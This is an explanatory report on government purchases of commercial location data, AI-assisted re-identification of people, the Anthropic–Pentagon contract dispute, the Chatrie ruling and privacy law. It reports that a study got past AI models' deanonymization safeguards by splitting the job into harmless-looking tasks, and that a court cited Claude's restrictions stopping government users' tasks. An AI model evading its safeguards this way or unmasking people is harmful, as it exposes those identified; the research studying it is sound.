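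This is the closest published test of what the attorneys general fear, but its measured precision is based on only 19 names, so the true figure could be a good deal lower. The simulated traces also started from correct addresses. Real broker data has gaps and errors, and the researchers imitated only some of these after studying a commercial dataset. However, they used only free public sources, while a federal agency can also buy address histories from companies such as LexisNexis.

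At $2.24 per phone, trying to name the owners of 10,000 phones at a demonstration would cost an agency $22,400, which would hardly discourage it. Trying to name the owners of 200 million phones would cost about $450 million, so cost still discourages an agency from trying to name everyone.

### Names from anonymized text

Agencies also have records of interviews, tips, messages and posts, and removing names from these records protects people less than it once did. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 Hacker News users and let it search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67 percent) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each profile cost $1 to $4.

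Two of the 2026 studies used interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to particular scientific works using ordinary AI models with web search. Li avoided the models' safeguards against this by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks. Lermen and colleagues identified nine of 33 scientists from the same collection. Neither study could fully confirm its matches, because Anthropic had not published the names.

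In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built a test with known answers. They took 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about themselves, and had a model write an invented interview with each. They then removed the names and asked 15 model setups to identify the people. The five best setups identified 47 to 48 percent of them. In the six strongest setups with web search, 18 to 45 percent of all proposed names were right, compared with 89 to 97 percent of those the models marked as high confidence. An agency could therefore discard most of the bad guesses automatically by keeping only the high-confidence names. It would have to test each model first, because one model's high-confidence answers were right only 44 percent of the time.

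Wen and Li also found that instructions to protect privacy worked less well than they seemed to. The instructions cut the models' accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 percent on the transcripts used for that test. But in 37 percent of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it during its search. Even if an agency's AI assistant refused to state names, its search records might contain them.

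### Religion, health and politics

An agency can learn sensitive things about people with little or no AI. The name of an app can be enough to suggest a user's religion, as with the Muslim prayer apps whose location data the US military bought. A map of where a phone has been can be just as revealing. The attorneys general cite Mobilewalla, a broker that the FTC accused of selling data showing visits to places of worship, medical facilities and domestic abuse shelters.

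AI can draw conclusions from many weak clues. A 2024 study described by Thees and colleagues found that language models could infer people's location, income and sex from short public posts with up to 85 percent accuracy, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. Other studies cited by Just Security found that models can infer political views from text that never states them.

These inferences are still guesses. A phone that spends every Tuesday morning at a cancer clinic may belong to a patient, a nurse or a man who drives his mother to her appointments. More data can make one explanation more likely, but if an agency wrongly classes the man as a cancer patient, he cannot correct the mistake unless he knows about it.

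An agent can combine these operations by typing a question in plain language. The AI turns the question into searches, runs them across the databases and writes an answer from the results. ICE's planned Penlink assistant would let agents work this way with billions of communication records. An agent would no longer need to know how each database works, or to start with a suspect. Just Security gives the example of an analyst who asks which people in a dataset are likely to take part in a protest against ICE. No database records that, so the AI would have to determine what counts as evidence, and the analyst might not notice how it had done so.

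### How a small error rate affects many innocent people

When an agency searches a whole population for a few people, even a very accurate system can produce mostly wrong matches. Suppose an agency searches the records of 200 million devices for 1,000 people involved in a crime, using a system that flags 90 percent of those people and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else.

Suppose an agency uses an AI system to search 200 million devices for 1,000 that belong to targets. If the system finds 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other devices, it flags 900 target devices and about 200,000 others, so only about one in 223 flagged devices belongs to a target. For half of the flagged devices to belong to targets, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 222,000 of the others.

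Further filtering can help a great deal, depending on how the agency does it. The table uses invented figures to compare the first search with three alternatives. Both second checks keep 90 percent of the targets who reach them.

| Search | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 million devices, one check | 900 | About 200,000 | 0.4% |
| The same, then an independent check with a 0.1% false-match rate | 810 | About 200 | 80% |
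| The same, then a related check that wrongly passes 10% of the innocent | 810 | About 20,000 | 4% |
| Only 100,000 devices, including 50 targets, one check | 45 | About 100 | 31% |

The second row is the best case because it assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is hard to achieve if both use location data. A man who lives beside the square where the suspects met will look suspicious on both checks for the same innocent reason. The last row shows the benefit of starting with a smaller group, such as phones near one crime scene, where a larger share of the devices belong to targets.

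The high precision in the experiments is consistent with this. Lermen and colleagues reached 99 percent precision in a test where every profile had a match, and they warn that guesses are likely to be wrong when a match is very unlikely to exist. Thees and colleagues measured whether their agents could name a phone's owner. An agent could correctly name the man beside the square without giving any reason to suspect him.

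Filtering also intrudes on the privacy of the people it clears. To rule out 200,000 people, the agency has to look further into their lives, perhaps by finding their names and checking their jobs, messages and friends. At the price Thees and colleagues report, trying to name everyone on the first list would cost about $450,000, which a large agency could easily afford. Cheap re-identification could therefore encourage agencies to investigate long lists of weak matches that they would once have discarded.

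An officer may not realize how weak a match is. Just Security warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer, and notes that an analyst may fear more blame for ignoring a true match than for acting on a false one. The person flagged could lose an immigration benefit, face extra questioning at the border or end up on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge.

### What federal agencies are known to do

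Most of the public evidence concerns what agencies buy, and much less concerns what AI does with the data afterwards. ICE's use of FALCON-SA is documented, as are its licenses for Webloc and Tangles, which the attorneys general describe as "powered by AI". The licenses do not show how ICE's agents use the AI features. The Penlink assistant was still a plan in October 2026.

The military has also bought data on a large scale. According to Just Security, several branches have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes people's browsing history. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. The Pentagon therefore has both the data and the models, but no public record appears to show that it or any other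 federal agency has used a language model to identify Americans from bulk location data.

Experts disagree about how likely that is. In *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, Nazzaro (2026) reported that Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Nazzaro that people should look at what the government is capable of, because uses tend to come later. Both can be right, since an agency may later use a capability in ways it didn't intend when it acquired it.

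### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

A contract dispute gave the clearest sign that the military wanted AI for purchased data. Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified networks under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

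Anthropic refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) argues that powerful AI can assemble the scattered records the government buys "into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". Amodei, the company's chief executive, supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but not for domestic mass surveillance.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and called such surveillance illegal, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*. He also objected to a private company dictating terms for military operations, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said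 the Pentagon was "not the FBI" or DHS, and that it was "crazy" to suggest it wanted to spy on people.

The Pentagon and Anthropic probably meant different things by "surveillance" in their talks. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, which Scott wrote for EPIC, quotes a New York Times report that the Pentagon made a request about bulk commercial data during these talks. The 133 groups cited this request in their March letter. The newspaper reported that Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on material collected under FISA but wanted a binding promise about commercial data. Just Security argues that the Pentagon does not count its data purchases as mass surveillance. If so, the Pentagon could sincerely promise to obey the law and still run AI on all the data it buys.

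OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the talks failing. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this would have left data from brokers available. On 2 March, after a public backlash, the two sides agreed to add wording that prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

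OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. OpenAI also runs its own safety systems on the models, keeps security-cleared staff involved, and can end the contract if the department breaks it. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

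Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* asks what they mean for Americans whose records an agency picks up incidentally in a large dataset, and EFF raised a similar objection. For example, an analyst searching a bulk dataset for foreigners might process millions of Americans' records without deliberately tracking any of them. OpenAI's clause does explicitly cover purchased data, which federal law does not clearly do. But the clause binds the Pentagon only when the department uses OpenAI's models, and it has other suppliers.

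The government punished Anthropic for refusing. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin permanently blocked the measures challenged in that case but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

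A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result in the other case on 25 September. It voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on supply chain security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. The judges also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, which supports the Pentagon's complaint that a supplier's rules can interfere with its work.

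Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, and they leave open whether it may use AI to analyze purchased data about Americans. Amodei has said that Congress should settle that question. On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its decision (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

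## Whether the Fourth Amendment covers data the government buys

The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches and seizures. Courts ask whether officials carried out a search and, if so, whether it was reasonable. A search for evidence of a crime normally requires a warrant to be reasonable. If buying location records is not a search, the amendment does not limit the purchases. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether it is. It has ruled several times on data that police demanded from companies, most recently in *Chatrie v. United States*, three months after the attorneys general sent their letter.

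### From phone booths to phone records

Until the 1960s, the Supreme Court mostly looked for a physical intrusion on someone's property to decide whether a search had occurred. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had recorded a man's calls with a device fixed to the outside of a public telephone booth. The Court held that this was a search even though the agents never entered the booth. Later courts adopted the test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate opinion, under which officials conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

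Two cases in the 1970s then produced the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to others. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators had obtained a man's canceled checks and deposit slips from his bank. The Court held that he had voluntarily given the bank this information and had taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialed on his home telephone. Taken literally, the doctrine would remove protection from almost everything in a data broker's files, since nearly all of it comes from people's use of companies' services.

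*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police investigating a string of robberies obtained 127 days of records from Timothy Carpenter's phone carriers with a court order that required less than probable cause. The records showed which cell towers his phone had connected to, about 101 times a day, and placed him only within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days or more of such records was a search. It refused to apply the doctrine because the records reveal far more than checks or dialed numbers do, and because people do not really choose to share them, since phones create them automatically and are hard to live without. The Court called its decision narrow, left *Miller* and *Smith* in place, and did not say whether police could get less than seven days of records without a warrant.

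### The *Chatrie* decision

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Video showed him apparently talking on a phone as he approached, but the police had no suspect. They got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about every phone inside a boundary drawn on a map, and served it on Google. Google's Location History feature recorded the position of a user's phone about every two minutes.

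According to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the warrant set out three steps. Google first gave the police the locations, without names, of 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The police then chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements inside and outside that area, still without names. Finally, the police chose three users, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential neighborhood right after it.

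The warrant gave the police almost no rules for choosing which users to seek further data on. They first sought it for all 19 users and cut the list to nine only because Google insisted. For three of those nine, the data showed trips to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

The lower courts agreed that the evidence could be used but disagreed about why. The trial judge thought the warrant unconstitutional but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence that police gathered in reasonable reliance on a warrant later found invalid. A panel of the Fourth Circuit appeals court found no search, because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of data to Google. The full appeals court then split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

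On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, found Location History more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*. It could place a phone within about 20 meters, logged its location about 720 times a day and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. Users could also read and edit the record, much as they would a personal journal. The government argued that obtaining two hours of location data was not a search because the data revealed too little. Kagan replied that a short period can include a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that police with access to a complete record can choose the hours they want.

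The government also argued that Chatrie, unlike Carpenter, had chosen to share his location, because he had to turn the feature on. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly pressed people to turn it on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often it would record their location or that the police might get the data. She also wrote that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something, and that they do not give up their protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". That reasoning applies to far more than Google's feature, and Kagan's examples of apps that rely on a phone's location include weather apps.

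Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote but would abandon both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. He considered the data Chatrie's property, partly because Google's terms described it as the user's information and let him edit, export or delete it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with Kagan and would also have held that at least the second and third steps violated the Constitution.

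Justice Samuel Alito dissented, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett each joined parts of his opinion. Alito thought the third-party doctrine should decide the case, and he objected that the Court was issuing an opinion that would not change the outcome for Chatrie. Barrett wrote separately that she accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements.

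The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether each step of the warrant rested on probable cause and described the search specifically enough. The appeals court can also reconsider the good-faith exception, which will almost certainly defeat Chatrie, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Google has stored Location History on users' own devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants, so the decision matters mainly for other companies that hold location data.

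### The case for buying without a warrant

In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the police had forced a company to hand over the data. *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment*, a 2021 paper by the law professor Orin Kerr, makes the fullest argument that agencies may buy similar data without a warrant.

Kerr begins with *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), in which an undercover detective bought two magazines from a bookstore clerk, who was then charged with distributing obscene material. The Supreme Court held that the detective had neither searched the store nor seized the magazines, because he had accepted an offer open to the public. Kerr argues that before *Carpenter* the same rule covered databases, because only the company had rights in its records and it was free to sell them.

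*Carpenter* gave customers rights in those records too. Kerr thinks this makes no difference, because when several people share control of something, any one of them can usually let the police search it. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), for example, the Supreme Court accepted that a woman could consent to a search of the bedroom she shared with a suspect. In 2018 an appeals court held that Pennsylvania State University could give investigators an employee's work emails without a warrant. Kerr argues that a phone company has even more control over its location records, because it creates them for its own purposes and customers may not know they exist. On this view, a broker that buys such records gains the same power to consent, and so does each later buyer.

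Kerr argues that even if the government's purchase of data is a search, the seller's consent makes it reasonable.

Others doubt that a purchase is a search. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so an app maker or broker that gathers location data on its own initiative does not violate it. For the amendment to apply, the agency's purchase or use of the data must itself be a search. *End-Running Warrants* (Sobel, 2023) argues that both defenders and critics of the purchases have neglected this problem. Courts had never directly addressed it, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

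A related argument is that an agency may buy whatever anyone else can buy. The Supreme Court has let police examine garbage left at the curb and look into a backyard from an airplane, partly because members of the public could do the same. This argument is strongest for data that is cheap and easy to get, such as the military personnel records that Duke researchers bought for cents apiece.

Most government bodies that have considered the question have concluded that they can buy data to avoid the Constitution's restrictions, though some disagree, according to an abstract by the law professor Matthew Tokson in barnoldlaw's *Data Buying* (2023). Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) write in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* that ICE sees no Fourth Amendment problem in location data tied to an advertising ID instead of a phone number. They call this claim spurious because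 analysts can work out whose device it is.

*Chatrie* makes ICE's argument harder to defend. The data Google provided at the first two steps included no names either, yet the Court told the Fourth Circuit to test every step of the "search process" against the rules for warrants. ICE could reply that Google had the names and eventually supplied them, while a location broker may have none. But the AI agents that Thees and colleagues tested could often find a name for about $2, so that difference may give a phone's owner little protection.

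### The case that payment should not matter

Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*, compares these purchases to police paying a landlord $100 for a spare key when they have no warrant to search the tenant's home. The comparison identifies a weakness in Kerr's argument. A landlord owns the building but cannot consent to a search of a tenant's apartment, and a hotel clerk cannot let the police into a guest's room. A roommate, however, usually can consent to a search of shared space.

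Much of the disagreement is about whether a data broker is more like the landlord or the roommate. Kerr thinks the company's claim is stronger than a roommate's, because it uses the records constantly and the customer often cannot see them. He accepts that emails and other private content might be different. His critics can reply that secrecy should not increase the company's power, because someone who does not know that a broker has her location records has had no chance to object to their sale.

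Tokson (2024) argues that phone data remains "functionally private" even after a company has collected it. He writes that apps' permission requests are often misleading and typically do not mention that the company may sell the data. He therefore rejects the idea that people waive their constitutional rights in the data by using an app.

Dorf on Law's *Government Purchases of Sensitive Private Data* (2021) argues against the claim that agencies can buy whatever the public can. It relies on *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that police had searched a home by measuring its heat from outside with a thermal imager. Private citizens could in theory have done this, but they generally did not. Similarly, most people could not afford the surveillance products that agencies buy, and the data is normally kept in large blocks without names until an agency examines it.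 On this view, the purchase is the government action that ends the person's privacy. Criminal Legal News reports that some vendors do not sell to private buyers at all, which makes the comparison with garbage at the curb even less convincing.

*Kyllo* is an imperfect precedent for the critics. It concerned a home, where the Fourth Amendment has traditionally been strongest, and the Court ruled as it did partly because few people used thermal imagers. If ordinary people began buying each other's location histories, the critics' argument from *Kyllo* would weaken even though the harm to privacy would grow.

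Kerr allows for an exception if agents could routinely get anyone's location history with either a warrant or enough money. Courts might then have to restrict purchases, he writes, to preserve what *Carpenter* achieved. He saw no need for this in 2021 because the Internal Revenue Service had used location data from the broker Venntel in only two investigations, without useful results, and it was unclear whether *Carpenter* covered data from apps.

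Both facts look different now. *Chatrie* protected location data from a phone's apps, and the FBI's director has defended buying commercial data as a regular practice. But a judge who wanted to apply Kerr's exception would still lack the most important evidence, which is how often agencies buy data instead of seeking a warrant.

### What the wording of *Chatrie* implies for purchases

Lawyers on both sides can find support in Kagan's opinion. Near the beginning, she writes that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" location information, which does not describe a purchase. Elsewhere she writes that they conduct a search when they "acquire" or "access" it, and an agent who buys a license and searches a broker's database does both. Alito, in dissent, read the opinion broadly, to mean that police now need a warrant whenever they access cell-phone location information held by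 a third party. But a dissent does not bind other courts, and dissenters often stress how far a majority's reasoning might go.

Commentators also disagree about the decision's breadth. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it "narrow and incremental" and describes it as a ruling on compelled production. Kerr had argued in the *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) that obtaining Chatrie's records was probably not a search. After the Court ruled the other way, he called the result "an expansive pro-privacy opinion" in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*. Neither comment settles whether the Fourth Amendment covers purchased data, because the case did not involve a purchase.

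The passage most useful to critics rejects the idea that people who use their phones in ordinary ways are sharing information that companies can let be "freely passed on to the government". The phrase seems to cover companies that hand over data willingly as well as those that obey an order. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that, once the law rejects this idea, it makes little sense for Fourth Amendment protection to depend on whether the government paid for the data.

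Kerr's argument from consent is harder to dismiss, because it concerns whether a search is reasonable, and *Chatrie* decided only that a search had taken place. But part of Kagan's reasoning counts against it. In *Matlock*, the Court said that people who share property accept the risk that one of them will let the police search it. Kagan did not accept that Google's users had knowingly taken the risk of sharing all their movements. If using Google's own feature did not mean accepting that risk, it is hard to see how opening a weather app could mean accepting a search arranged by a broker the user has never heard of.

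The government could point out that, unlike Location History, a broker's copy is not a journal the user can read or edit. But neither were the phone company's records in *Carpenter*, which the Court also protected. The distinction might matter more to Gorsuch, who relied on Chatrie's contractual rights over his data, since people may have few such rights over what a broker holds.

*Chatrie* makes it hard to argue that people have no protected interest in the location data that brokers sell. The government's better argument is now that the seller can consent on their behalf. The decision's reasoning also weighs against this argument, but a lower court could accept it without contradicting the Supreme Court's holding.

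A ruling for the critics would also leave many purchases unaffected. Kagan's holding covers phone location data. The law firm WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* concludes that *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law, though they cover less and less of modern technology. Alito thought Amazon purchases and Google searches still fell under the third-party doctrine. At the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's July panel, *Re-Drawing the Privacy Line* (2026), Laperruque treated shopping records and heart-rate data from fitness trackers as unsettled. Airline ticket records look more like the bank records in *Miller* than like phone location data.

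Intelligence agencies such as the Defense Intelligence Agency could also argue that their data purchases are reasonable without a warrant, because Kagan described the warrant rule as it applies to searches for evidence of a crime. The ban that the attorneys general want would make that argument irrelevant.

### Why courts have not answered the question

Criminal defendants bring most Fourth Amendment challenges, and they can do so only if they know how the police found the evidence. Agencies take extraordinary steps to keep their purchases out of court documents, according to *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, an article in the Michigan Law Review. Some vendors' contracts forbid agencies from mentioning the data in legal proceedings. Criminal Legal News reports that some agreements require police to drop a prosecution if a court might make them reveal details of the service.

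Police can more easily keep their use of purchased data secret because they can use it for a lead and then gather the evidence for trial in other ways. The police record of the Goliad County case, for example, did not mention Webloc. Someone the police never charge is even less likely to learn of a search. To sue, that person would generally have to show that an agency had looked at their records, but the agency and the vendor have the proof.

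A defendant who does discover a purchase may still not get a ruling on whether it was lawful, because judges can sometimes admit the evidence under the good-faith exception without deciding that question. Carpenter lost under this exception after winning in the Supreme Court. The exception may apply less readily to purchases, because officers who bought data usually have no warrant to rely on. Any challenge would also be slow. The Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie* seven years after the police applied for their warrant.

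Writing in the summer of 2026, after *Chatrie*, Resch found no court that had directly decided whether agencies may buy location data without a warrant, and none appears to have done so by early December. Courts have continued to rule on data that police demand rather than buy. Tim Cushing reported in August, in *3rd party doctrine*, that a federal judge in Mississippi had upheld the rejection of FBI applications for "tower dumps", lists of every phone that connected to a cell tower during a given period. The federal appeals court that covers Mississippi had ruled in 2024 that geofence warrants are always unconstitutional.

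Such rulings could make brokers more attractive to investigators who cannot get a warrant for every phone in an area.

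## What existing federal privacy statutes leave open

Congress could restrict data purchases even if the courts decide that the Fourth Amendment does not. So far it has limited what brokers may sell to certain foreign countries, but has mostly not restricted their sales to US agencies. EPIC (2026) notes in a one-page briefing that federal privacy laws generally do not regulate such sales, and that the exceptions cover only certain industries or kinds of information. Three broader laws still affect the purchases. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts some of the companies that hold data, while the Privacy Act of 1974 and the E-Government Act of 2002 regulate the agencies.

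### The Electronic Communications Privacy Act

The 1986 act covers companies that offer communications services to the public, such as phone companies, email services and messaging apps. These providers generally may not voluntarily give the government records about their customers, with exceptions for emergencies and customer consent. Investigators therefore have to compel the provider to hand the records over. In practice, they need a warrant for the contents of messages but only a subpoena for basic details such as a customer's name and address. For many records in between, they can use a court order based on specific facts indicating that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. The police used this kind of order in *Carpenter*, before the Supreme Court required a warrant for records of a phone's location over a long period.

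The rule on customer records covers only disclosures by communications providers to government bodies, and most data brokers are not communications providers. Whether a location record can lawfully be sold to the FBI therefore depends on who sells it.

| Sale without legal process or the customer's consent | Does the 1986 act forbid it? |
|---|---|
| A phone company sells location records to the FBI | Yes |
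| A phone company sells location records to a broker | No, though a separate telecommunications law restricts such sales |
| A broker sells location records to the FBI | Generally no |
| A weather app sells location records to the FBI | Usually no, because the app does not provide a communications service |
| An email company sells the contents of messages to a broker | Yes |

*How Law Enforcement and Intelligence Agencies Are Buying Your Data from Brokers* (2023), a report in the record of a House Judiciary Committee hearing, calls this a loophole in the act. Its examples of data that federal agencies get from brokers also include license plate scans and communications records.

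Kash Patel told senators that the FBI's purchases comply with the 1986 act. He is probably right if the bureau buys from ordinary brokers. His claim would be harder to defend if a phone company knowingly used a broker to pass its customers' records to the FBI, because the act forbids a provider to "knowingly divulge" them to the government. Patel did not name the FBI's suppliers, so outsiders cannot check which kind of purchase the bureau makes.

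The attorneys general cite the 1986 act as an example of Congress updating the law to keep up with technology, but the act also shows how such updates can become outdated. Congress wrote its rules for the companies that carried people's communications, but a weather app could later collect a more detailed record of someone's movements than a phone company had.

### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act regulates federal agencies, not data brokers or app makers. It protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents, which leaves out many of the people ICE is looking for.

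Most of the act's rules apply only if an agency has a "system of records", meaning a group of records it controls and from which it retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier. The agency must describe the system in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and may keep only information relevant and necessary to its lawful purposes. It generally needs a person's written consent to disclose their record to anyone else, including another agency. But it can share records without consent for "routine uses" announced in advance, or when the head of another agency requests them in writing for law enforcement.

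An agency with a Webloc license could argue that it has no system of records under the Privacy Act. The data may stay on the vendor's computers, outside the agency's control, and an agent who draws a boundary on a map is searching by place rather than by a personal identifier. An agent who follows one advertising ID could say that it belongs to a phone rather than a person, although that argument is weak if the purpose is to find the phone's owner. The act is much more likely to apply once the agent identifies the owner and files the results under the owner's name.

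A federal appeals court in Washington held in 1996 that whether these rules apply depends on how an agency actually retrieves its records, not how it could. An agency might therefore avoid them even if its database could find anyone by name, as long as its staff did not normally search it that way. AI could make this easier. A federal agent could ask an AI assistant which devices visited both a clinic and a protest, and get a list of people to investigate without entering anyone's name.

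Agencies that mainly enforce criminal law can also exempt their systems from much of the act by issuing a rule that explains why. They then don't have to limit themselves to relevant and necessary information, or let people see and correct their records. An exempt agency must still publish a notice disclosing that the system exists, what kinds of people and records are in it, and how it routinely uses the records. The letter from the New Mexico Department of Justice overstates the exemption by suggesting that no notice is required. But the notice may leave out the sources of the records, so a reader might not learn that the agency bought them from a broker.

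The Privacy Act limits the records agencies can keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as by protesting or worshipping, and no agency can exempt itself from that limit. But the limit does not cover records relevant to authorized law enforcement work, and an agency that monitors a protest is likely to say it is looking for crimes.

People have little chance of winning damages for a violation. They must show that the agency acted intentionally or willfully and that they suffered actual damages, which the Supreme Court in 2012 limited to financial losses. A woman distressed to learn that an officer had unlawfully looked up her visits to a doctor could not recover damages unless she had also lost money.

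### What Congress assumed in 1974

The attorneys general argue that Congress wrote the law enforcement exemption under different circumstances. They rely on Friedman and Citron's *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance*, a 2024 law review article about police agencies that gather data in bulk on people they have no reason to suspect. According to the letter's account of the article, members of Congress included the exemption because they expected to pass a separate law on criminal justice databases soon afterward, but they never did. The letter also quotes the article's claim that law enforcement databases at the time "did not amass records indiscriminately, but were based on suspicion" about particular people, property or transactions.

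That is a fair description of the main police databases of the period, such as the FBI's national crime database, which held entries on wanted people and stolen cars. It does not describe government surveillance in general. The FBI had spied on civil rights and antiwar activists through a secret program called COINTELPRO, which Friedman and Citron discuss, and the Army had kept files on civilians who took part in protests. Congress knew in 1974 that agencies collected information about people they did not suspect of crimes, which is partly why it limited records of First Amendment activity.

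The more important change since then is scale. Agents in the 1960s had to choose which people and groups to watch. A Webloc license lets an agent look up the past movements of people nobody had thought to watch when those movements took place. A member of Congress in 1974 could reasonably have exempted criminal files from the relevance rule without expecting the exemption to cover such a database.

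This history is a good reason for Congress to amend the act, but it would probably not persuade a judge to ignore an exemption in the text. Friedman and Citron also ask for less than the attorneys general. They accept that police may have good reasons to collect some data in bulk, but would allow it only with approval from elected bodies, public disclosure, proof that it works, safeguards and court review. The attorneys general would ban purchases of the most sensitive data even if an agency met all of these conditions.

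### The E-Government Act and the 2023 audit

The E-Government Act requires an agency to complete a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information. The assessment must explain what the agency will collect and why, how it will use and protect the information, and who will receive it. The agency must publish the assessment if practicable, but can withhold it to protect security or sensitive information. National security systems are exempt.

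This requirement fits data purchases better than the Privacy Act does, because it does not depend on how agents search the data. It also covers information that someone could reasonably use to identify a person indirectly, as analysts do with location records. But an agency can find that a purchase would seriously harm people's privacy and still go ahead. Outsiders also have trouble enforcing the requirement. In 2019, an appeals court dismissed EPIC's case over assessments for a census question on citizenship, because EPIC could not show that the lack of adequate assessments had harmed its members.

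The 2023 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general showed that some agencies paid little attention to the requirement. Senators had asked for an investigation in 2020, after reports that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was buying phone location data. The auditors examined how CBP, ICE and the Secret Service bought and used "commercial telemetry data". Villegas Bravo (2024) explains in *DHS Disregards Internal Policies and Avoids Fourth Amendment Protections* that this term means phone location data.

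All three agencies had bought and used the data without first getting the approved assessments required by law and department policy. EPIC's *DHS OIG* (2023) quotes the inspector general as saying that the agencies lacked the internal controls to ensure compliance. The auditors also blamed the department's Privacy Office for not enforcing its own rules. They found the agencies' policies on using the data inadequate too, and described a CBP employee who had used it to track coworkers with no investigative purpose.

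The inspector general made eight recommendations, including that ICE stop using the data until it had an approved assessment. ICE refused, arguing that the data could produce leads investigators would otherwise miss, although it said it stopped using the data later that year.

ExposeFacts' *ICE, CBP, Secret Service All Illegally Used Smartphone Location Data* quotes Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union as saying that a proper assessment could only have concluded that "the privacy impact is extreme". Even if he is right, ICE could have published that conclusion and then legally bought the data. The audit is therefore evidence that the agencies broke the law and that obeying it would not have required them to stop. A ban would make the purchases illegal, but agencies that skipped a paperwork requirement for years might also find ways around a ban that nobody enforced.

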